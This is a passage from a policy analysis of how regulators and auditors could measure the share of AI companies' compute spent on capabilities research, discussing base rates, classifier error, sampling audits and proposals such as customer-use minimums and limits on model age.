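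The comparison with intruders fails at a frontier lab. Axelsson remarked that a network would have a serious problem if 30% or more of its activity were intrusive. But at a company whose business is building better models, research can take far more than 30% of the compute in a normal week.

### How much of a lab's compute goes to research

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Serving customers cost $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware subtracts this and up to $640 million for free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about 66%, for training, research and internal use.

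The 66% is the outlet's minimum estimate for the three uses combined. Capabilities research could account for less, because internal use presumably includes things like accountants asking Claude about spreadsheets. Some of the research is also safety work. If safety took 6% of R&D compute for the whole period, as Anthropic reported for one week of July, removing it would leave about 62%. So 60% is a reasonable round number for the lab example, though the real figure could easily be ten points away.

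The accounts may also change. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a preliminary prospectus with a cover warning that its information is incomplete. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, has the same warning.

A share of spending also differs from a share of GPU-hours, because the price of a GPU-hour varies a lot. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) explains that Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and moves capacity to wherever it is most productive. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between serving and research. In the third quarter, its compute bill rose to $9.9 billion, and it blamed an operating loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term capacity that cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic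 revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If the chips that serve customers cost twice as much per hour as the research chips (an invented ratio), then spending 27% of the budget on them would buy only 16% of the GPU-hours.

The most detailed figures for OpenAI are older. Epoch AI estimated the company's 2024 compute spending from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference, plus an amount on research compute that its accounts spread over several years at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed two years, or $2 billion, which puts R&D at about $5 billion of the $6.8 billion total (74%). Assuming three years would raise the share to 77%. The documents included projections for the last quarter, and the inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models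 in its own products.

Only about $500 million of the $5 billion spent on R&D compute paid for the final training runs of released models, according to Epoch AI. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If a test flagged only those final runs, its flags would almost never be wrong, but about 71% of the compute it didn't flag would be R&D.

Newer figures for OpenAI are rougher. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $9 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 total of about $17 billion. On these figures, R&D's share was a little over half. The $9 billion and $17 billion figures may not cover the same spending, so this is weak evidence that the share fell.

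Anthropic's share moved the other way, from about half in the first half of 2025 to 66% a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's figures. That change would raise the imaginary test's precision only from 91% to 95%, but it would raise the research share of the passed work from 11% to 18%. An auditor who kept using the 2025 base rate would trust the passed work too much by 2026.

### The base rate outside the labs

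There is much less evidence about everyone else. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they used two-thirds of their compute for R&D, that would be less than a third of the world's total. This is only a rough guide, because smaller developers also do research, some of it perhaps near the frontier.

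The figure of 50 research jobs in 10,000 is a guess, and nobody seems to have published one for an ordinary cloud. The true number would depend heavily on the customers. Microsoft owned the data centers where OpenAI did its training, research and inference in 2024, so that one customer could have greatly changed Microsoft's base rate.

A provider should therefore use a separate base rate for each customer. The same flag is probably right on a frontier lab's account and probably wrong on a shoe retailer's. But the judgment then depends mostly on who the customer is. A covert project would choose an account that looked like the shoe retailer's, because the provider would be most likely to dismiss a flag there.

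### Counting jobs or GPU-hours

The cloud's base rate would be much higher as a share of GPU-hours. If its 50 research jobs used 2,000 GPU-hours each on average and its 9,950 ordinary jobs used 20 each, research would be 0.5% of the jobs but 33% of the GPU-hours (100,000 of 299,000). If the test is no more likely to err on large jobs than on small ones, the flagged jobs would use 109,900 GPU-hours, 82% of them for research, even though 96% of the flagged jobs would be ordinary.

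The count of jobs measures how many people would have to explain themselves to an auditor, and the GPU-hours measure how much of the compute under a cap the flags describe correctly. The two measures were similarly far apart in the Shanghai AI Laboratory log.

The detection rate can also differ depending on whether it is measured by jobs or by compute. If one pretraining run uses 90,000 of the 100,000 research GPU-hours and the test misses only that run, it has caught 98% of the research jobs but 10% of the research compute. A developer could truthfully advertise the 98%, but the test would be useless for enforcing a cap on compute.

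Counting false flags by project may be more useful for planning an auditor's week than counting them by job or tool call. A product team that launches 300 nearly identical jobs might receive 300 false flags, and a single conversation could clear them all.

### What to do with a flag

For a cloud provider, a flag justifies a quick second look but not suspending the customer, who is probably innocent. The test would still be useful, because the provider could set aside about 90% of its jobs while missing only five that were research. If each of the 1,040 flagged jobs took half an hour to check, checking them all would take 520 hours, or about 12 hours for each research job found.

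Security teams face the same choice. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alarm costs too much when real intruders are rary, and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals. A cloud provider could do something similar by waiting until a second test, based on different evidence, had also flagged the job. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, precision would rise from 4% to 29%, and a third test would raise it to 79%. But requiring all three flags would catch only 73% of the research, and the tests' mistakes would rarely be independent. For example, a shop's nightly retraining job would trip several tests for the same reason every night.

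In a frontier lab, a flag adds little information, because a reader would already have guessed that the work was research. The unflagged work deserves more attention. In the example, 600 of the 4,200 unflagged GPU-hours were research, and a company trying to stay under a cap would have an incentive to let that number grow. An auditor could count flagged work as research unless the company showed otherwise, then spend most of the available time on a random sample of the unflagged work.

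The sample need not be large. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 14% of the compute classed as non-capabilities were really used for capabilities research, a sample of 30 would contain about four research projects on average and would have about a 1% chance of containing none. This assumes that a reader could recognize research from the company's own description.

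### When flags become a percentage

For a cap on research compute, an accurate total matters more than a correct label for every job. Errors can partly cancel in the total, since the test misses some research and flags some ordinary work. In the lab example, the test flags 58% of GPU-hours and the true share is 60%, so the errors nearly cancel.

Wrong flags and missed research cancel out much less when research is rarer. If a company spent exactly 10% of its compute on research, the cap in Lifland's example, the test would flag 9% of its compute correctly and another 9% wrongly, so the company would appear to spend 18% on research. A company that did no research would appear to spend 10%.

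An auditor who knew the error rates could correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

For the company at the cap, this gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is its true share. But the correction is accurate only if the error rates are. If the false-positive rate were really 12%, the test would flag 19.8% of the company's compute, and an auditor still using 10% would calculate a share of 12.3%, wrongly putting the company over the cap.

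Flags would also become less reliable if a slowdown worked. In Dean and Larsen's made-up disclosures, capabilities work falls from 66% to 20% of compute. The imaginary test's precision would fall from 95% to 69% over the same period, without any change to the test.

### The test that nobody has run

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for telling capabilities research from routine work, or a set of jobs with known purposes that could be used to measure one. A company with good internal records could measure the error rate in a few months and publish the counts of right and wrong classifications without releasing the logs.

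The people who label the jobs should not see the test's answers, and they should use evidence that the test doesn't have. If the labelers and the test both rely on job names, they will agree even when the names are wrong. The best arrangement is probably for the person who ran a job to explain its purpose, and for an outside evaluator with access to design documents and messages to label it independently. Labelers should label each job twice, once for its aim at launch and again about six months later, when it is clearer whether a flagship model used the result.

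A random sample of 1,000 cloud jobs would include only about five research jobs, far too few to measure the detection rate. The researchers would need to add extra research jobs and then adjust the results to the real base rate. If they tried the imaginary test on 500 research jobs and 500 ordinary ones and skipped the adjustment, they would report a precision of 90%, even though only 4% of the test's flags would be correct in the cloud.

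Measuring the false-positive rate would also take many ordinary jobs. If a test makes no mistakes on n of them, we can say with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. A perfect score on 600 jobs would show that the rate was below 0.5%, roughly what the cloud needs for flags to be right half the time. Showing that it was below one in 2,000 would take 6,000 jobs with no mistakes. The jobs should come from many separate projects and more than one company, since 6,000 copies of one nightly job would prove very little.

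A single false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of jobs. Suppose 9,000 of the cloud's ordinary jobs are routine and the test wrongly flags 5% of them, while the other 950 belong to product teams developing models and the test wrongly flags 57%. The average is about 10%, but most of the false flags fall on a small group of engineers. The researchers should count each kind of mistake separately, both in jobs and in GPU-hours.

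| What the job was | What the test called it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a product | Research | An engineer has to justify ordinary work |
| Safety research | Capabilities research | A cap restricts work that it was meant to protect |
| Nightly retraining | Research | One team gets the same false flag every night |
| Small trial of a new training method | Ordinary work | Early research goes uncounted |
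| Synthetic data for a flagship model | Customer inference | The company's research share looks too low |

"Cannot tell" answers need their own row, because a test could avoid most mistakes by refusing to judge the hard cases. Security researchers have tended to study a detector's false alarms less closely than the intrusions it catches. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) argue in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that false alarms deserve the same depth of analysis. Here that would mean examining the wrongly flagged jobs to find out what caused the errors. If the cause were a shared script name, for example, the fix might be easy.

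The researchers would have to repeat the measurement after a cap or treaty took effect, because until then engineers have little reason to care how a classifier labels their jobs. Afterward, some would disguise their jobs, and product teams tired of explaining their work might too.

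## How do current proposals handle the doubtful cases?

Some proposals require a label for every job and rely on audits to limit labeling mistakes. Others set rules that an auditor could enforce without knowing why most jobs ran, such as a requirement that companies use most of their compute to serve customers. Both still leave an auditor some things to classify.

### Labeling everything and auditing the labels

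Lifland proposes audited compute reports, which he calls verified compute allocation disclosures. The auditors have to establish that the company used the compute they can see as it claimed, and that it has no hidden compute.

Lifland's best argument is that almost every other way of slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs the same records. A government that wanted to approve each large training run before it began would need an account of all of a company's compute to know that no unapproved run was under way elsewhere. Even a law that only required safeguards would need some way to hold a company back until they were in place. Lifland describes his confidence in these arguments as medium.

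He also argues against delaying only the big training runs. Researchers would keep improving algorithms in the meantime, and the unused improvements would build up into what he calls a software overhang. Models might then improve suddenly once the runs resumed, and rivals could steal the improvements before that. Anthropic's recent delay may be an example. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, but smaller internal R&D continued, according to Mynavi News. If some of those smaller jobs are capabilities experiments, Anthropic could recover part of the delay later. Outsiders can't tell how much without a breakdown of the small jobs, which are the hardest to classify.

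A week after Lifland's post, Dean and Larsen set out a procedure in which a company logs its jobs, then converts the hours on its different chips to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. The conversion ratio can change research's share of the total. If research ran on 1,000 H100s and customer service on 1,000 newer chips, research would be 33% of the total if each newer chip counted as two H100s, and 25% if it counted as three. The company would therefore publish its ratios.

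AI classifiers and people label each workload as capabilities or non-capabilities, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in service. In the sample disclosure, 7% is idle and 66% goes to capabilities. Leaving the idle chips out of the total would raise the capabilities share to 71%, so a cap would have to specify whether the total includes them.

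The published report would include the shares, the auditor's unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate. Dean and Larsen want it published where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety framework that companies file under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and later move to financial disclosures or a direct legal requirement. They expect executives and directors who could be liable for the numbers to check their staff's labels more carefully.

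The blogger thezvi gives a reason to doubt the starting point. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and he takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and write a different one "for real".

When compute advanced safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work in the figures it published in September, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. Under Dean and Larsen's stricter definition, even an experiment that was mostly about safety but made Heron slightly better would count as capabilities work, whereas Anthropic's rule would count it as safety work. A company could therefore report quite different safety shares under the two definitions without mislabeling anything.

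News reports also disagree about what Anthropic's 6% and 12% safety figures measure. The Indian Express treats both as shares of AI research compute. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes them as 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources, spent on safety monitoring. A public disclosure would have to state what each percentage is a share of.

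### What a sample of 30 projects can rule out

Readers of Dean and Larsen's disclosure could judge the labels from its random sample of 30 non-capabilities projects, which favors large ones. If a share m of the compute labeled non-capabilities is really capabilities work, the chance that none of the 30 projects reveals it is

(1 − m)^30

If 9.5% of projects were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would contain no mislabeled projects about 5% of the time. So if a reader finds nothing wrong in the sample, we can say with 95% confidence that the mislabeled share is below roughly 10%. Lowering that limit to 3% would take a sample of about 100 projects, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300. If one of the 30 turned out to be capabilities work, the mislabeled share could plausibly be as high as 15%.

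The effect of mislabeled work that a sample misses depends on the size of the category sampled. Suppose a company reports that 10% of its compute went to capabilities R&D and 25% to other R&D, and a sample of the other R&D finds no mislabeled work. Up to 9.5% of that category, or 2.4% of all compute, could still be mislabeled. The company's true capabilities share could then be 12.4%, well above a 10% cap.

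A report every two weeks would produce 780 descriptions a year, enough in principle to rule out a mislabeled share of 0.4%. But the same large projects would keep coming up, so the number of independent checks would be much smaller.

The calculation also assumes that readers recognize capabilities work whenever they see it. If they recognize only half of it, finding none in a sample of 30 rules out only shares above about 19%. Readers are most likely to misjudge the mixed projects that caused the doubt, and they would be relying on the company's own descriptions. An auditor who could read the code and talk to the team would do better.

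Dean and Larsen don't think their baseline procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a real limit would have strong reasons to bias the results. The risks they list are deception by executives, conspiracies hidden from leadership, and gaming the metric without outright lying. They argue that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is a projection for a system that no company is publicly known to have run, so it should carry less weight than a measured error rate.

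It also matters what the 6% is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company reporting 10% might be spending 16% on capabilities, and a 10% cap would be very hard to enforce. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 10.6%. Either error would be small enough that a fall from 66% to 20%, the size of the slowdown in Dean and Larsen's example, could still be confirmed.

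### Rules that depend less on purpose

The AI Futures Project, which published Lifland's post, had proposed several rules in August that would require fewer judgments about purpose. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Any training would break the rule, whatever it was for. Chip measurements that detect training would therefore be useful, but they would not show whether an inference job served a customer. The group regards a pause as a stopgap.

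For a longer slowdown, one proposal recommends either minimum shares of compute for certain uses or a government limit on the age of the models that companies use in AI research. The minimum shares could be, for example, 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. The argument for these rules is that regulators who have to argue with better-informed companies about the purpose of their work will probably lose many of those arguments.

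An auditor checking the 70% minimum would have to know whom a job served. This is easier to establish than why somebody ran it, because a customer has a contract, pays bills and can be asked. The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower protections and interviews with whistleblowers might suffice if penalties were harsh enough, but it would prefer auditors with extensive access.

Some cases would still be doubtful, such as tuning Heron for the insurer, because the minimum covers only inference. It is also unclear which chips to include. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which explains how the organization estimates companies' compute from outside, calls it debatable whether to count the capacity that cloud partners such as Amazon and Google use to run a developer's models. Suppose a developer uses 60 of its own 100 units of compute for customers, and a cloud partner uses another 40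 to serve the same models. The customer share is 60% without the partner's chips and 71% with them, so the developer would pass only if those chips count.

The minimum would also be a drastic change. According to an estimate in Tom's Hardware, serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic says in its filing that customer demand exceeds its available compute, so it could probably sell much of the extra capacity, though perhaps not at current prices.

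The safety minimum relies on the group's publication rule, which removes most of the incentive to mislabel capabilities work. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published its results and code. They would still have to rule on requests to keep parts secret, with instructions to ensure that any capabilities progress was published.

The AI Futures Project would start the safety minimum at about 5% of compute, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities work. If the arrangement produced useful safety research and not too much capabilities progress, the government could raise the minimum to 25%. Starting low is a sensible way to deal with doubtful work, because the initial rule is safe even if all of that work is capabilities research. The group also considers a version without publication, in which auditors would again have to judge the work's purpose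 by checking that it was safety research. They would also estimate how much the company would gain by using the findings in frontier models.

### Limiting the age of models used in research

Under the age limit, a company could use a model for AI R&D only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Software automatically records much of the evidence an auditor would need, such as the model version behind each request. The auditor would still have to decide whether the model's work counted as AI R&D but, if the rule had no exceptions, not whether the R&D was for safety or capabilities.

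The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Another of its options is to combine the age limit with the safety minimum and forbid safety research on the rest of the compute, so that publication would determine which work was exempt.

In a fast-moving field, the age limit has an advantage over the minimum shares. By the group's modeling, it would slow progress less at first and more later, when models were more capable. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept the limit more easily, because they would expect it to slow progress only a little.

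In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a similar but much shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and asks for legislation built on five principles, including audits, embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Anthropic's 14-day trial applies only to models that advance the frontier. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he compares it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

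Both waiting periods exempt safety research, so somebody might have to sort thousands of sessions a day to identify it. A rule without exceptions would avoid the sorting, but safety researchers would lose access to the newest model, the one they most need to study.

Any waiting period also needs a starting date. Mynavi News describes the 14 days as running from the end of training. But Heron 2 might finish pretraining in March, go through reinforcement learning until June and receive small updates every few weeks after that. If each update restarted the clock, researchers might never be able to use the model. If the clock started in March, the wait could end before there was a finished model to examine. A regulator would probably have to define how large an update must be to count as a new model.

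The table shows what an auditor would still have to decide in four cases from earlier sections. The entries are inferences from the wording of the proposals. The last column assumes that a model less than nine months old helped with the work.

| Case | Audited labels | Minimum shares for customers and published safety work | Nine-month age limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel for serving customers | Whether it also speeds up research | Almost nothing | Whether writing it counts as AI R&D |
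| Heron tuned for an insurer | Whether work for a customer can count as capabilities work | Whether training for a customer counts as serving one | Whether the tuning counts as AI R&D |
| Safety experiment that also improves Heron | How large the improvement is | Whether the company published enough of it | Whether safety work is exempt |
| Publisher's solutions later used for training | Whether they fed into training | Whether the company kept a promise not to train on them | Whether writing training data counts as AI R&D |

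### Acting only above a threshold

The August plan by Fist and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would avoid many of these decisions by applying only above its danger threshold. The government would list the risky research activities in advance. Resources that companies moved away from those activities could go to inference and new applications or, according to the Institute for Progress, to making further automation safer. An ordinary fine-tuning job would need no label unless it fell under a listed activity.

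The threshold depends on information held mostly by the companies. Fist and colleagues therefore want the companies to publish what they know about the science of AI progress, how well AI performs specific research tasks, and how far they have automated their own research. They would leave these disclosures voluntary, but they support legal requirements on risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the published descriptions of how a model should behave.

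One bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, avoids the need to sort jobs. Among other things, it would require reports about an internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI. This requirement depends on the model's ability, which testers can measure, but "materially" would need a definition as much as "capabilities research" does.

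### Secrecy and privacy

Companies object that detailed disclosures would reveal trade secrets. Fist and colleagues reply that the leading US and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general technical information, and that the public's interest in automated research outweighs commercial concerns about the rest. They would let companies disclose some recent breakthroughs only to the government. Lifland's scheme can also work without publication, since its essential part is that auditors verify the allocation, but a secret figure would do less to reassure competitors or the public.

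Auditors need much more than the published percentages. Amodei wants evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, and thezvi reports that the companies have so far given them less than that, partly to protect intellectual property. Limited access is a bigger obstacle for audited labels than for a customer minimum, because an auditor could check much of the minimum from contracts and billing records without seeing a training method.

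The AI Futures Project acknowledges that some direct ways of checking compute use, such as monitoring network traffic, could expose users' data, but thinks technical measures might reduce the problem. It also suggests using AI auditors, because a company can shut one down and wipe its memory after the review. An AI auditor would still make mistakes on doubtful cases, and wiping its memory would make them harder to investigate unless it left a record of its reasons.

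### Researchers and engineers doing ordinary work

Either approach could hinder safety research. If mixed experiments count as capabilities work, they compete with the next flagship model for the same limited compute. If safety work has to be public, a company may refuse to let its safety team use production code and algorithms, and the team may end up studying a less relevant system. To address the second problem, the AI Futures Project proposes letting researchers ask auditors for more secrecy case by case. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

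The proposals offer less to product engineers. A cap on a company's total doesn't require anybody to accuse an individual, so a wrong label on job 4418207 would use up 384 GPU-hours of the company's research allowance and might not affect the engineer at all. If the company were close to its cap, though, managers might cancel her next job to be safe. An appeals process like the one for safety researchers would help, but somebody would have to staff it, and there seem to be no public estimates of what any of this would cost.

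### Who decides, and how long they have

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan makes the regulator a single point of failure. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that rules for the few companies that can afford large legal teams would also let those companies write the rules and keep others out. The AI Futures Project recognizes part of this danger and argues that compute shares are harder to abuse than case-by-case risk assessments, because the same percentage applies to every frontier company and violations are easier to see. This argument is good for a customer minimum but weaker for audited labels, since an official who decides how to count doubtful jobs could be lenient with one company and strict with another.

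Companies that agreed among themselves on a cap could also face antitrust problems. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that US law might treat a pacing agreement as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output. Existing legal protections cover only part of the risk, so the firm recommends involving the government and possibly passing new legislation. A company that published its own compute shares without any agreement with its rivals would presumably run less risk.

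The most common objection is that a US slowdown would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind and would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers currently learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates a gap of 6 to 7 months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese companies couldn't follow the US so closely. It concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

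The AI Futures Project expects a purely domestic slowdown to gain at most about a year, which would limit the time a regulator had to settle the doubtful cases. An international agreement could last long enough to revise complicated rules. If the one-year estimate is right, a US regulator would have good reason to start with a rule that auditors could apply immediately, such as the customer minimum, and to test audited labels on past records while that rule was in force.
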